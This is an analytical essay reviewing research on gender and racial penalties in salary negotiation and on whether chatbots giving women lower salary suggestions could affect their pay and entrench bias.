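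The salary audits are a poor guide to how chatbots give advice about meetings. A model may suggest a lower salary to a woman because it has learned that women earn less, and there is no equivalent statistic for how to respond to an interruption. Judging by the older letters and interview answers, a chatbot might advise women to be more tactful than men. But it could equally have learned from career books that tell women to interrupt back, and so advise them to be bolder.

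A researcher could easily test whether meeting advice differs by sending a chatbot matched requests about a colleague who keeps interrupting, then counting how often it suggests objecting on the spot, talking to the colleague afterwards or going to the manager. Each ethnic group would need a separate comparison, because a stereotype of one group as aggressive and another as passive could lead to opposite advice, and an average across all minorities would hide both effects.

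## Are women and ethnic minorities penalised for negotiating?

In experiments, evaluators have often liked women less after they asked for more money, and have awarded lower salaries to Black job seekers who bargained more than expected. But most of this evidence comes from simulated hiring, and the best-known experiments are almost twenty years old. The belief that women rarely ask for more also looks out of date, at least for business graduates. A chatbot that suggests a woman open with a lower figure could therefore be reflecting a real risk or an outdated pattern.

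### The backlash experiments

*Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations* (Bowles, Babcock and Lai, 2007) reports four experiments on how people react to candidates who ask for more. In three of them, participants played a manager and rated a candidate. The candidate was either a woman or a man, and either asked for more or accepted what they had. The candidate's other answers were the same for everyone. Bowles later co-wrote the 2026 audit of AI negotiation advice.

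The settings became more realistic from one experiment to the next. In the first, students read a résumé and interview notes for a summer internship at a bank, and the candidate who bargained wanted more pay and asked about perks such as a gym membership. In the second, college-educated adults read the transcript of an interview with an internal candidate who already had an offer for a management job. In the third, actors performed the same interview on video. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, for hireability in the first row and willingness to work with the candidate in the others.

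| Evaluators | Man, didn't ask | Man, asked | Woman, didn't ask | Woman, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 students, interview notes | 5.94 | 5.26 | 6.19 | 4.63 |
| 236 adults, transcript | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.94 | 2.80 |
| 95 men, video | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.85 | 3.43 |
| 152 women, video | 4.49 | 3.09 | 4.53 | 3.68 |

Negotiating lowered women's ratings in every row of the table. It also lowered men's ratings, but by less than half as much among the students. The drop for men was not significant in the transcript experiment or among the men who watched the video. The women who watched the video marked men down by 1.40 points and women by 0.85, but this difference was not significant. Overall, the video evaluators penalised women no more than men.

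In all three experiments, evaluators rated a woman who asked lower than a woman who stayed silent, but only the students clearly rated her below a man who asked. In the transcript experiment, the woman who asked scored only 0.22 points below the man who did, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance could explain that gap. Most of the difference in how asking affected men's and women's ratings came from the candidates who kept quiet. Evaluators rated the quiet woman 0.70 points above the quiet man, and the woman who asked lost that advantage. The men who watched the video reacted in much the same way. A woman deciding whether to ask will still care about the comparison with staying silent, because it shows how asking could change the way she comes across.

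In the transcript experiment, asking lowered women's ratings by 0.95 standard deviations, a large loss for a single paragraph in an interview, and men's by 0.17. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random evaluator would rate the woman who asked lower than another random evaluator would rate the woman who did not ask about 75% of the time. For men the figure would be 55%, where 50% would mean that asking made no difference.

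In the video experiment, evaluators saw women who negotiated as about as competent as those who didn't, but less nice and more demanding. These differences accounted for evaluators being less willing to work with the women who negotiated. This fits the prescriptive norms for women described earlier.

A milder tone made no detectable difference. Of the candidates in the transcript experiment who asked for more, half said only that they would like to be paid at the top of the range and to be eligible for a bonus. The other half said that they deserved it, and suggested a bonus of 25% to 50% of salary although junior managers did not normally get one. Women faced about the same penalty for both approaches. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that polite wording will protect a woman from backlash.

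None of these evaluators had a budget or a vacancy to fill, or had to work with the person afterwards. The experiments measured first impressions, so they don't show how much money the penalty would cost someone or how likely they would be to lose the offer. Each group of male evaluators in the video experiment had only 19 to 28 people, so the finding that the penalty depends on the evaluator's gender needs support from other studies.

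Some evidence of a penalty comes from schools in Wisconsin, where a 2011 law let districts set teachers' pay individually instead of following a union agreement. *Gender Differences in Negotiation* (Recalde and Vesterlund, 2023), a review of attempts to reduce these differences, describes a study of this change by Biasi and Sarsons (2022). There was no gender gap in pay before the change. Afterwards, women's pay fell by 0.8% relative to men's, or $480 on a salary of $60,000. The gap appeared in districts with male superintendents but not in those with female ones. Women who worked under men were also less likely to have negotiated, so the gap could reflect women's reluctance to ask as well as how they were treated when they did.

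Newer research suggests that people prefer negotiating with women. HCAMag's *Why people prefer negotiating with women, according to research* reports on five studies of more than 2,000 negotiations, which Charlotte Townsend of Cornell University and her colleagues published in June 2026. Researchers in this field measure trust, rapport and satisfaction as well as money because, as PsyPost explains, these feelings often predict whether people want to do business again. This preference is consistent with the backlash experiments, since people may enjoy negotiating with women on average and still like a particular woman less when she asks for more than they expected.

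### Fear of backlash

Women may ask for less because they expect a penalty, whether or not they would receive one. In the fourth experiment by Bowles and colleagues, 341 people took the candidate's role and chose between the script that asked for more and the one that didn't. Most preferred not to ask. Women were more reluctant than men with a male manager, but not with a female one. Women's greater nervousness explained the gender difference with a male manager, but conscious predictions did not, since women and men were about equally likely to expect that the manager wouldn't want to hire them.

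Amanatullah and Morris (2010), in *Negotiating gender roles*, proposed that women's fear of backlash depends on whom they are bargaining for, since pressing hard can look caring when done for a friend but selfish when done for oneself. They asked participants how high a salary request could go before the other side would see them as pushy and punish them for it. Women expected backlash when negotiating for themselves but not for someone else. When negotiating for themselves, they asked for about 15% less than men and made larger concessions.

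This finding has not held up well. *Explaining gender differences in negotiation* (Mazei, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a close replication in which the gap between women and men did not depend on whether they were negotiating for themselves or for someone else, either in the backlash they expected or in the salaries they requested. A public database of replications lists the outcome for Amanatullah and Morris as mixed. The lack of a difference between the two situations doesn't by itself show whether women still ask for less, because the gap could be equally large in both or absent from both. But it weakens the case for the common advice that a woman should imagine she is bargaining for a friend.

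That advice has some experimental support. Recalde and Vesterlund cite work by Bear and Babcock (2017) in which imagining a close friend reduced men's advantage in a negotiation. The original explanation, that women don't fear backlash when they act for others, is now in doubt, but the advice could work for another reason, such as by giving people a more ambitious target.

### Wording that appeals to the relationship

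If asking makes a woman seem less nice, she could try to justify her request in a way that shows concern for the people she works with. Researchers call this a relational account. Bowles and Babcock (2013) tested it with recorded scripts in which an employee asked for more pay. In the softened version, the employee expressed concern for the working relationship and gave an excuse for asking, such as that a team leader had suggested it.

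According to Recalde and Vesterlund, these scripts made evaluators more likely to grant the request and more willing to work with the employee. Both effects matter, because a woman gains little if she protects her image by weakening her request. The result also helps explain why the milder tone in the 2007 experiment did not work. That script made the request more modest but gave the manager no reason to see it as legitimate or good for the team.

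So far, the evidence only covers how people judge a script, but negotiations usually continue after it. A manager may check whether the team leader really suggested negotiating, and an applicant from outside the company has no team leader to cite. Women also seem reluctant to use relational scripts. In a 2020 study by Mazei and colleagues, also described in the review, women underestimated how well these scripts work and more often chose assertive or neutral ones. They may have misjudged the scripts, or they may dislike having to justify a raise by their concern for others.

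A chatbot that drafts a warmer email for a woman could be applying this research, or writing warmly just because she is a woman. The wording of the draft can help show which. A relational account gives a reason for the full request, whereas a sentence such as "I'd be grateful for any flexibility" only makes the request easier to refuse.

### Do women ask less often than men?

A 2003 book by Babcock and Laschever popularised the claim that women don't ask. In their study of graduates with a master's in business administration (MBA), 57% of men but only 7% of women negotiated their first salary. A laboratory experiment seemed to confirm the claim. Students were told that pay for a word game could vary and were then offered the lowest amount, and women objected less often than men. But the experimenters knew each participant's gender and judged the responses themselves, so their expectations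 could have influenced the result. In *Now, Women Do Ask*, Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) say they know of only one replication, which found no gender difference.

Kray and colleagues checked the claim against newer records from a leading American business school. Among 990 MBA students who graduated between 2015 and 2019, 54% of the women and 44% of the men said they had negotiated their job offer. A nationally representative sample of Americans, offered a bonus for accuracy, guessed on average that the figures were 47% for women and 64% for men. They wrongly expected men to negotiate more, and a model trained on what people write about women and negotiation could easily make the same mistake.

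Asking more often did not bring the women equal pay. Among 1,939 of the school's alumni, women earned about 20% less than men, and adjusting for who had asked barely changed the gap. (The paper gives 22% because it treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) The only significant gender difference among seven pay-related experiences was that more women reported trying to negotiate better pay and failing. The analysis did not adjust for industry or type of job, so the women may have been asking in jobs that paid less or had less room to pay more. Also, only 22% of the alumni the school contacted had answered the survey.

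*Do Women Ask?* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2018) suggests a similar problem outside business schools. It used a representative survey of Australian employees and workplaces from 2013–14, and found that women asked for raises and promotions as often as men but were less likely to get them. This is more relevant to most workers than a survey of MBAs but, like the alumni data, it can't show that an employer would have agreed to the same request from an otherwise identical man.

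It is less certain whether women now ask *more* than men. Kray and colleagues reanalysed nine earlier studies of salary negotiation, with 5,108 participants, and added two samples of their own. When they pooled the individual answers, men were more likely to negotiate in the 1980s, the gap closed around 1994, and women were more likely to negotiate from about 2007. But some studies had more women and others more men, so in pooled data, differences between studies can look like differences between the sexes. When the researchers compared women and men within each study and then combined the results, they found no overall difference. Nine or eleven studies are also very few for estimating a trend over thirty years.

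Other evidence still suggests that women ask less in some settings. Female teachers in Wisconsin were 12% to 23% less likely than their male colleagues to say that they had negotiated their pay at various points in their careers. A broader meta-analysis, which Kray and colleagues took as their starting point, combined surveys with laboratory behaviour and hypothetical scenarios and found a small tendency for men to negotiate more. Recalde and Vesterlund conclude from several studies, including a field experiment by Leibbrandt and List (2015), that the gap shrinks when people know that something is negotiable and what the range is.

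How much women ask for is as relevant to an AI coach as whether they ask. In a separate negotiation exercise with 445 MBAs, Kray and colleagues found that women requested an average salary of $118,673 and men $116,052. The differences in requested salary, bonuses and shares were not significant. A chatbot that suggests $2,408 less to women, as the model in Born and colleagues' first experiment did, would therefore not reflect how women in this group behaved. Roussille's study of requested salaries, however, did find a gender gap.

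### Does asking pay?

People who negotiate usually get more than people who don't, but this may be because they choose good moments to do so. Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018), in *Knowing When to Ask*, tested this by taking that choice away. They recruited 292 Stanford students and assigned each to be a worker or a firm. Workers earned a contribution of $10, $15 or $20 by doing sums and other small tasks, and firms earned $20 or $25. The computer paired each worker with a firm and suggested a random wage between $4 below the worker's contribution and $2 above it. A worker who had contributed $15 might see $11, $13, $15 or $17.

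In one version of the experiment, the worker could accept the suggested wage or negotiate by anonymous chat for up to three minutes. In the other, every worker had to negotiate. If the two sides failed to agree, the worker got the suggested wage minus $5, and the firm also lost $5.

Women with a choice negotiated 66% of the time and did well. They ended up above the suggested wage in 74% of these negotiations and below it in 13%. This looks like a good argument for negotiating every time. Yet when women had to negotiate, they made gains no more often, while the share of all rounds in which they lost money rose from 9% to 33%. (The 9% includes rounds in which women accepted the suggested wage, which is why it is lower than 13%.)

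When the women had a choice, they judged well when to negotiate. They did so 88% of the time if the suggested wage was below their contribution, but only 44% of the time if it matched or exceeded it. When the wage was already that high, having to negotiate cost them an average of $0.79 a round. Most of their losses came from settling for less than the suggested wage, since forced negotiations failed no more often than chosen ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 398 people at the University of Pittsburgh and again found that forced negotiation hurt women.

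Backlash can't explain these losses, because nobody knew the other person's gender. Men were no better than women at choosing when to negotiate, so the experiment gives no reason to push women in particular to negotiate more. Yet in small online surveys, 75% of American respondents said that women should negotiate their salaries more often, while 54% said the same of men.

The size of the risk in the experiment depends on the $5 penalty, whereas a real candidate who is refused can normally still take the original offer, though Exley and colleagues mention an assistant professor whose offer a college withdrew after she tried to negotiate. For someone who has a written offer and asks politely, the experiment probably makes asking look riskier than it is. It is more useful as evidence that bargaining position matters. A woman whose offer is below the going rate has a much stronger reason to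 ask than one whose offer is already generous.

Women and men can also negotiate from unequal positions. In another experiment that Recalde and Vesterlund review, a manager divided pay between two employees who had been randomly assigned to a more or a less profitable task. Only those with the more profitable task raised their pay by negotiating. Related research found that colleagues and managers ask women more often than men to take on work that doesn't lead to promotion, and that women agree more often. Women could therefore gain less from negotiating even if employers respond to men and women in the same way.

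#### Training

There is little evidence that negotiation training helps women, though it should if they lacked only skill or courage. In a trial with 1,335 job seekers in Thailand, some received local salary figures and a half-hour course in negotiation, and a control group received nothing. A year later, men who took the course reported salaries 3.3% higher than men in the control group, but women reported no gain. In a follow-up survey of 208 participants, the course had made women more likely to believe that employers would react badly to negotiation. The salaries were self-reported, so the men may have exaggerated, but the trial casts doubt on coaching that gives everyone the same script.

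Recalde and Vesterlund conclude in their review that teaching women to negotiate like men is likely to backfire, and that changing the rules of pay-setting has worked better. (Vesterlund also worked on the forced negotiation experiment, so the review is not entirely independent of it.) Giving women information may be more promising than general encouragement. Cortés, French and colleagues found that information can nudge women to negotiate when they stand to gain a lot from it, which fits the idea that the right advice depends on a woman's offer.

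### Black job seekers

There is much less research on ethnicity. *Bargaining while Black* (Hernandez, Avery and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how evaluators treat Black and white job seekers. In the first, more racially biased evaluators expected Black job seekers to negotiate less than white ones. In the second, evaluators gave lower starting salaries to Black job seekers who went against that expectation. Each additional offer or counter-offer an evaluator believed a Black job seeker had made was associated with a starting salary about $300 lower. The third study suggested that this happened because evaluators became more reluctant to make concessions to Black job seekers than to white ones.

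This is a more direct form of penalty than the one in the gender experiments, because evaluators set a salary instead of only rating how much they would like to work with someone. An applicant who seemed to have made three extra offers would have lost about $900. The negotiations were still simulations, and the figure depends on how often evaluators *thought* an applicant had bargained, which may differ from how often he or she really did. Bias could therefore enter twice, once when evaluators judge how much someone has pushed and again when they decide how to respond. Evaluators also saw Black applicants who negotiated as more pushy than white applicants who did, according to Wake Forest University School of Business' *Want to close the pay gap?*

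Not every evaluator imposed this penalty, and *Bargaining while Black* reports a stronger one from people high in social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. A Black applicant can't know a manager's score on that scale, so the average penalty is a poor guide to how that manager will react. It is also no reason to advise Black candidates to open lower, because the studies linked the penalty to repeated bargaining, and a candidate who opens low may have to make more counter-offers to reach the same salary.

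We also can't estimate how evaluators treat Black women who negotiate by adding this penalty to the one in the gender experiments. Bowles and colleagues did not signal the candidates' race, and 91% of the people they recruited for the transcript experiment were white. An evaluator might see a Black woman who negotiates as breaking two expectations, or might hold a different stereotype of her. A result from pay policy shows why we need separate data on Black women. Many American states have banned employers from asking about past salaries, and Recalde and Vesterlund cite one analysis in which these bans raised the pay of white women only. Hernandez and colleagues compared only Black and white job seekers, so we can't infer from their work how evaluators treat Asian or Hispanic candidates who negotiate.

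### What an adviser could truthfully tell one person

If a woman has a written offer near the bottom of the advertised range, an adviser could accurately tell her that people who choose to negotiate usually gain, and that a low offer is a good reason to ask. It would also be accurate to add that some managers may warm to her less if she does, that this has appeared more consistently with male managers, and that linking the request to the team's interests has softened the reaction in experiments. None of this implies that she should ask for less. None of the gender experiments compared a high opening request with a slightly lower one, so they offer no basis for taking $2,000 or $15,000 off a woman's request. The nearest comparison is between the mild and the bold script, which drew about the same penalty.

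Men who asked for more on video lost 1.40 points with female evaluators, almost exactly what women lost with male evaluators. An honest adviser would therefore have to warn men about the risk too. A chatbot that warns only women is repeating a stereotype as well as reporting the evidence.

An adviser could not tell a candidate how likely a penalty is in their own case, or how severe it would be. The experiments measure the average reaction of strangers to a script, while a real manager may have worked with the candidate for years or may need to fill the post quickly. An adviser could tell a Black candidate that some evaluators resist concessions more when the negotiator is Black, but would have to add that the evidence comes from very few studies.

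There is even less evidence about the employment terms on which chatbots differ most. Born and colleagues point out that research on gender in job negotiation has focused far more on pay than on other terms. The students in the 2007 experiment read about a candidate who wanted a gym membership and a travel pass, but only alongside a request for more money. These experiments did not measure penalties for requesting equity or parental leave, so they give a chatbot no basis for moving equity down a woman's list to spare her a bad reaction, or for leaving parental leave off a man's.

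## Do people follow the advice, and does it change their pay?

No one has shown that gendered advice from a chatbot has changed anyone's pay. The audits measured only what chatbots recommend. A low recommendation costs a woman money only if it leads her to ask for less and the employer then pays her less as a result. Researchers have studied both steps, but separately and mostly outside salary negotiations. Many people say they follow advice from chatbots, and on one hiring platform employers offered women more when the women asked for more.

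### Do people act on AI advice?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of them said they had followed its advice. People who had discussed careers were less likely to say so (65%) than people who had discussed health (73%). (Relationships came in between, so all three topics are below the overall average, and the paper presumably counted them differently.)

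These are self-reports, and following career advice could mean anything from updating a CV to resigning. In a control group that chatted about hobbies instead, 60% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so people seem to say yes to this question fairly easily. Still, more than 60% reported following advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, so people didn't act only on trivial suggestions.

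*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment with 400 people, used a measure closer to a salary figure. It compared how far participants' choices were from an AI recommendation before and after they received it. A participant who started ten points further from the recommendation than another still ended about nine points further away. This suggests that most people barely moved. Giving them a rationale made no significant difference. A job candidate with no figure in mind might follow a chatbot more closely, but the experiment can't show that.

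Gendered advice is a form of personalisation, so it would matter if people trusted personalised advice more. The evidence conflicts. In the UK trial, 78% of people whose chatbot had their personal details said they had followed its advice, compared with 74% of those whose chatbot did not. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first conversation, those with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than those without one, though uptake rose with use in every group. One of the personalised chatbots had instructions to personalise on the first day but no information about its users, so the instructions may have put people off more than the personal details did.

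#### Do users accept stereotyped recommendations?

Users may even prefer gender-stereotyped recommendations. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two systems that suggested college majors based on what people liked on Facebook. One drew on the choices of people of the same gender. The other removed the gender direction from its numerical description of each user, much as Yan and colleagues later did inside language models. The second system was fairer and no less accurate on past data, but more than 200 students on average preferred the first. Whether they accepted a suggestion was also related to how strongly they associated that career with one gender.

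The comparison is flawed because the researchers also removed the second system's tendency to favour popular majors, so some students may have disliked its suggestions because they were unfamiliar, not because they were less gendered. The study also measured what students thought of the suggestions, not what they went on to study. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that user complaints will reveal biased advice, especially since each user sees only the advice they receive.

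Many people object when told about the bias. HR Dive reports that in the Harris survey, half of respondents said they were disappointed to learn that AI can recommend lower salaries for women and people of colour, a third were angry, and 16% didn't mind.

### Bargaining after AI coaching

Research on AI coaching often measures how ready people feel to negotiate rather than how well they do. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025), 267 people prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. They used either a specialised AI coach called Trucey, a handbook with the same negotiation theory as Trucey, or ChatGPT.

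| Average change after preparing | ChatGPT | Trucey | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to start a negotiation (5-point scale) | +0.36 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Fear of negotiating (5-point scale) | +0.14 | −0.19 | −0.10 |

All three groups became more willing to negotiate, with no significant difference between them. The study had no group without preparation, so some of the increase could have come from thinking about the task. The handbook raised people's sense of empowerment the most, and in follow-up interviews users described the AI guidance as wordy and fragmented. The study did not require participants to negotiate with an employer afterwards.

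*Choose Your Agent* (2026) did measure results, in negotiations between several parties. Groups without AI scored 0.537 on the main outcome, and groups with an AI coach scored 0.026 higher, with a standard error of 0.040. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 20%, so a useful benefit is possible. An AI adviser made almost no difference (0.006).

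An average effect could also hide opposite effects on different people. *Not My Truce* (2026) examines how the benefits of AI coaching vary with personality, and notes that earlier work mainly tests whether coaching works on average. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given women and men different chatbot advice and then compared the deals they reached.

The closest evidence on real pay comes from a randomised trial by Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025). Light encouragement to negotiate led more people to try and increased their pay gains. A large discount on negotiation coaching did not significantly change how many people tried. Women responded more strongly than men to both, which helped to narrow the gender gap. A chatbot that tells a woman to negotiate gives her similar encouragement, so she might gain from its advice even if it suggests a lower figure than it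 would give a man.

### From a higher request to a higher offer

The best evidence that requests affect offers comes from Hired.com, a recruitment platform used mostly for well-paid engineering jobs in the United States. Every candidate had to state the salary they wanted. Companies saw this figure with the résumé and, before any interview, sent a "bid" stating the salary they would be willing to pay. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, analysed records of more than 110,000 candidates and 460,000 bids.

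Women asked for 6.6% less than men overall, and 2.9% ($3,830 a year) less than men with comparable résumés. Companies bid 2.2% less for women than for men with comparable résumés, but this difference disappeared when Roussille also accounted for requested salary. Among the 7,582 candidates who received a final offer, women were offered 1.4% less, and differences in requested salary explained nearly all of that gap.

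This doesn't prove that lower requests caused lower bids. Education also stopped predicting bids once the analysis included requests, but less educated candidates probably ask for less because employers value them less. Women's requests could similarly reflect something that employers saw but the data did not capture.

A change to the website provides a better test. Until mid-2018, candidates typed their desired salary into an empty box. The platform then began filling the box with the median bid from the past year for candidates with the same job title, location and experience. Roussille compared San Francisco software engineers before and after the change, using data on more than 40,000 candidates and 200,000 bids.

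| Gap between men and women with comparable résumés | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requested salary | 2.9% | −0.6% |
| Companies' bids | 2.5% | −0.3% |

Women raised their requests by about 3.2%, and men asked for about the same as before. Companies had not been told about the new box, yet they bid about 2.6% more for women. Across groups of candidates, bids rose by about 0.91% for each 1% increase in requests.

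Candidates' requests did not cluster around the suggested median, so they were not simply leaving that figure in place. Roussille therefore thinks women had underestimated market salaries and seeing the figure corrected this. The original gap was largest, at close to 5%, for women with over ten years of experience, and the change essentially closed it for them too.

The effect on final salaries is much less certain. Only 2,476 final offers were available to compare, and the estimated 1.9-point narrowing of the gap has a standard error of 3.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with no change, although the paper's abstract says the new box also eliminated this gap.

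Women also did not get noticeably fewer bids after asking for more, which is more encouraging than the results of the backlash experiments. But a modest penalty is still possible. On average, 9% of candidates received a final offer, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in women's rate relative to men's runs from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 2.4.

The result may also depend on the setting. Companies were competing hard for engineers, women's requests rose by only a few percent, and a figure on an online profile may irritate employers less than a demand made in person. The platform changed the box for all of these engineers at once, so there was no control group, although Roussille found no sign that the kinds of women and men joining had changed.

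### A chatbot's figure and the pre-filled median

A chatbot can supply the same kind of information as the pre-filled box, and many people lack it. OpenAI cites research by Jäger and colleagues (2024) in which workers who would have gained or lost about 10% by changing jobs expected a change of only about 1%. Chatbots seem to affect some people's expectations. In a survey by Payscale, which sells pay software, 18% of 1,000 employees got salary information from AI assistants, and 27% of those said it had inflated their expectations (Fortune, 2025). That is only about 49 people, and we can't tell from the survey whether their new expectations were wrong.

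The most important difference is that the box showed the same number to women and men with the same job, location and experience, while chatbots in the audit by Born and colleagues suggested different numbers. The box also used recent bids from the companies that candidates hoped to work for, while a chatbot may rely on national averages or guess. Finally, the box appeared where candidates had to enter their request. A chatbot user has to remember the figure, decide to use it and say it to an employer, and may lose her nerve at any point.

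A biased suggestion could still help a woman who would otherwise have asked for even less. Suppose a woman would have asked for $126,000 without help, and an equally qualified man for $130,000. A chatbot suggests $131,000 to her and $133,400 to him, and both follow its advice. The advice favours the man, but she asks for $5,000 more than she would have, and the gap between their requests shrinks from $4,000 to $2,400. With different starting figures, the same advice could widen the gap. An audit can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure what users would have asked for without the chatbot.

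### When AI suggests the words

AI can also influence pay through the people who judge candidates. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 participants to assess two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John". As participants wrote their evaluations, an AI assistant suggested short phrases to complete their sentences. The suggestions for Jennifer emphasised stereotypically male traits such as ambition and analytical skill, stereotypically female traits such as empathy, or neutral traits, while those for John were always neutral.

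Participants who got the male-trait suggestions rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. This resembles the reaction to women who negotiated in the backlash experiments, except that Jennifer had done nothing assertive herself. The participants had described her that way with the assistant's help.

The experiment shows that a few suggested words can change a salary recommendation, at least when no real money is involved. It does not show what happens when a candidate uses the same words about herself. An employer might discount the praise as self-promotion or like her less for it. The researchers also chose which way the assistant pushed, and it probably pushed more consistently than an ordinary chatbot would.

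Suggested wording may also affect the writer's opinions. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science Advances* paper by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, which reports that biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues. If career advice has the same effect, a woman who sends a hesitant email written by a chatbot could come to see her own request as less justified. This is speculation, because opinions on social issues are quite different from beliefs about one's own worth at work.

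### What a lower starting salary could cost

Small differences in starting pay can add up because employers often give raises as a percentage of salary. Take the pooled gap of $5,820 from the four-model audit, and suppose that a woman starts on that much less than a man, both get 3% raises every year, and both work for 30 years. The total difference is:

*$5,820 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $277,000*

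The yearly difference grows from $5,820 in the first year to about $13,700 in the thirtieth. Without raises, the total would be $174,600. The choice of gap affects the total even more than the raises do, since the $2,408 gap from the single-model experiment would add up to about $115,000 with the same raises.

This calculation assumes that the whole difference in the salary requested becomes a difference in pay, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the difference lasts through every promotion and change of employer for 30 years. A new employer that pays the market rate could erase it, while one that bases its offer on previous salary would preserve it.

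A more cautious estimate would multiply the total by how closely users follow the advice and by how much of a change in their request reaches their pay. If both figures were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, the $277,000 would fall to about $69,000. The pension experiment suggests that the first figure could be much lower, and the Hired.com results suggest that the second could be higher, at least for initial bids.

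The cost of different advice about equity or parental leave is even harder to estimate, because a candidate who makes equity her first priority still has to decide how much to ask for.

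## Is advice that reflects real-world bias accurate help or entrenchment?

Advice that accounts for bias can help a user if it tells her about the risk and leaves the decision to her. A chatbot that silently lowers the figure it suggests to a woman or reorders her list does neither, even if the averages behind its advice are correct. One can defend the first practice and object to the second, as Hannah Riley Bowles of Harvard does. She has long advised women on tactics for dealing with biased managers, and she co-wrote the 2026 audit that criticises chatbots for giving women different advice.

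### The case for tailoring

An adviser owes loyalty to the client, who has to deal with employers as they are. If managers react worse to women who ask for more, a coach who doesn't tell a woman this leaves her less prepared. Sheryl Sandberg, who wrote *Lean In* and was then Facebook's chief operating officer, made this argument at a forum in 2017. According to Quartz's *The negotiating advice Sheryl Sandberg hates giving women*, she told women to justify a raise by its benefit to the team as well as their own merit, because a man can say "I deserve this" without it backfiring. She was sorry to give this advice, but thought getting women to negotiate well was the best way to end the bias.

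Bowles (2014) gives similar advice in *Why Women Don't Negotiate Their Job Offers*. She admits that such relational accounts drive some women crazy because they seem to give in to an unjust stereotype, but she answers that a movement needs pragmatists as well as idealists. In a column for Harvard's Program on Negotiation, she also tells readers to aim for both a raise and a good impression, since damage to their reputation could outweigh the benefit of the raise.

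The Washington Post's *Women work and the art of gender judo* (2014) draws on interviews with 127 highly successful women and warns that more straightforward strategies can backfire. This is weak evidence that the softer tactics work, because the interviews left out women who had used them and failed. Bowles and Babcock, in *A model of when to negotiate*, put the argument in economic terms. They say that a woman who doesn't ask may be responding rationally to her incentives, and that looking only at the immediate money hides this.

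The best reply is that loyalty requires an adviser to *tell* the client about the risk. Sandberg and Bowles both explain why they recommend a tactic, so a woman can reject it if her manager is different or she finds it demeaning. She can't do that if an adviser accounts for the risk only by suggesting a lower number. Their advice also changes only how a woman justifies her request, not how much she asks for.

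People who want to help women can also end up making decisions for them. In an online experiment by Exley and colleagues, people were more willing to take away a worker's option of avoiding a negotiation when the worker was a woman. That pushed women towards negotiating, whereas a chatbot that suggests a lower figure to women holds them back, but both replace a woman's own judgement with someone else's view of what is good for her.

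### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating a person according to their group's average because information about the individual is missing. For example, an employer might train women less because it believes they leave sooner on average. The employer need not dislike women, and may be right about the average. Born and colleagues apply the term to chatbots and see an ethical problem even where the averages are accurate.

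A correct average can be a poor guide to what one person wants. In a survey of Pakistani job-seekers, women were 7 percentage points more likely than men to prefer remote jobs. If 57% of women and 50% of men preferred them, and half the job-seekers were women, a coach who assumed that every woman wanted remote work and no man did would be right about 53.5% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

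A coach can also ask users about their plans. Users have little reason to mislead their own coach, whereas an employer might say that applicants hide their plans. The coach lacks this information only because nobody has asked for it, so the usual excuse for statistical discrimination, that reliable information about the individual is hard to get, is much weaker here.

The averages may also result from past discrimination. Geiger and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which women and minorities negotiate less aggressively because people often discriminate against them when they push for more. The next candidate would then get advice, based on those past requests, to hold back too. Born and colleagues make a similar point about preferences, which depend partly on workplace norms and on who expects to do the caregiving at home.

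All advice relies on averages, as a defender of tailoring can point out, and a coach who refused to generalise could not tell a user what nurses earn in Chicago. But her occupation and city help determine the pay she is asking about, and her gender is not part of the job. Her gender may affect how a manager reacts to her, and a coach can say so openly instead of building it into the salary figure.

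### How accurate are the models' averages?

For gendered advice to be accurate, models must also represent average gender differences correctly, but they often exaggerate them. *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) compared models' predictions of what women and men buy with real Amazon purchases by Americans. All the models associated vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, although women in the data bought them more often. A recommender that makes such mistakes serves its users badly even if judged only by results.

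*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models. The researchers told six models that a candidate had been chosen for a job, gave only the candidate's sex, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire about that person. They compared the gap between women and men in the models' answers with the gap in people's descriptions of themselves. On emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality, American women score 0.98 standard deviations higher than American men. In English, the gap was 1.76 for GPT-5.2, 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no more than 0.19 for three models developed mainly for East Asian users. Claude's gap in Korean was 2.04, five times the gap among Koreans.

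The "five times" figure is hard to interpret. For people, a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, while for a model it measures how much its answers vary when it repeats the task. A model that gives nearly the same ratings every time can therefore have a very large standardised gap even if its average ratings for women and men are close. Choi and colleagues also warn that describing a stranger differs from describing oneself. Still, the models' gaps in English range from 0.06 to 1.76, so they can't all be accurate for the same population.

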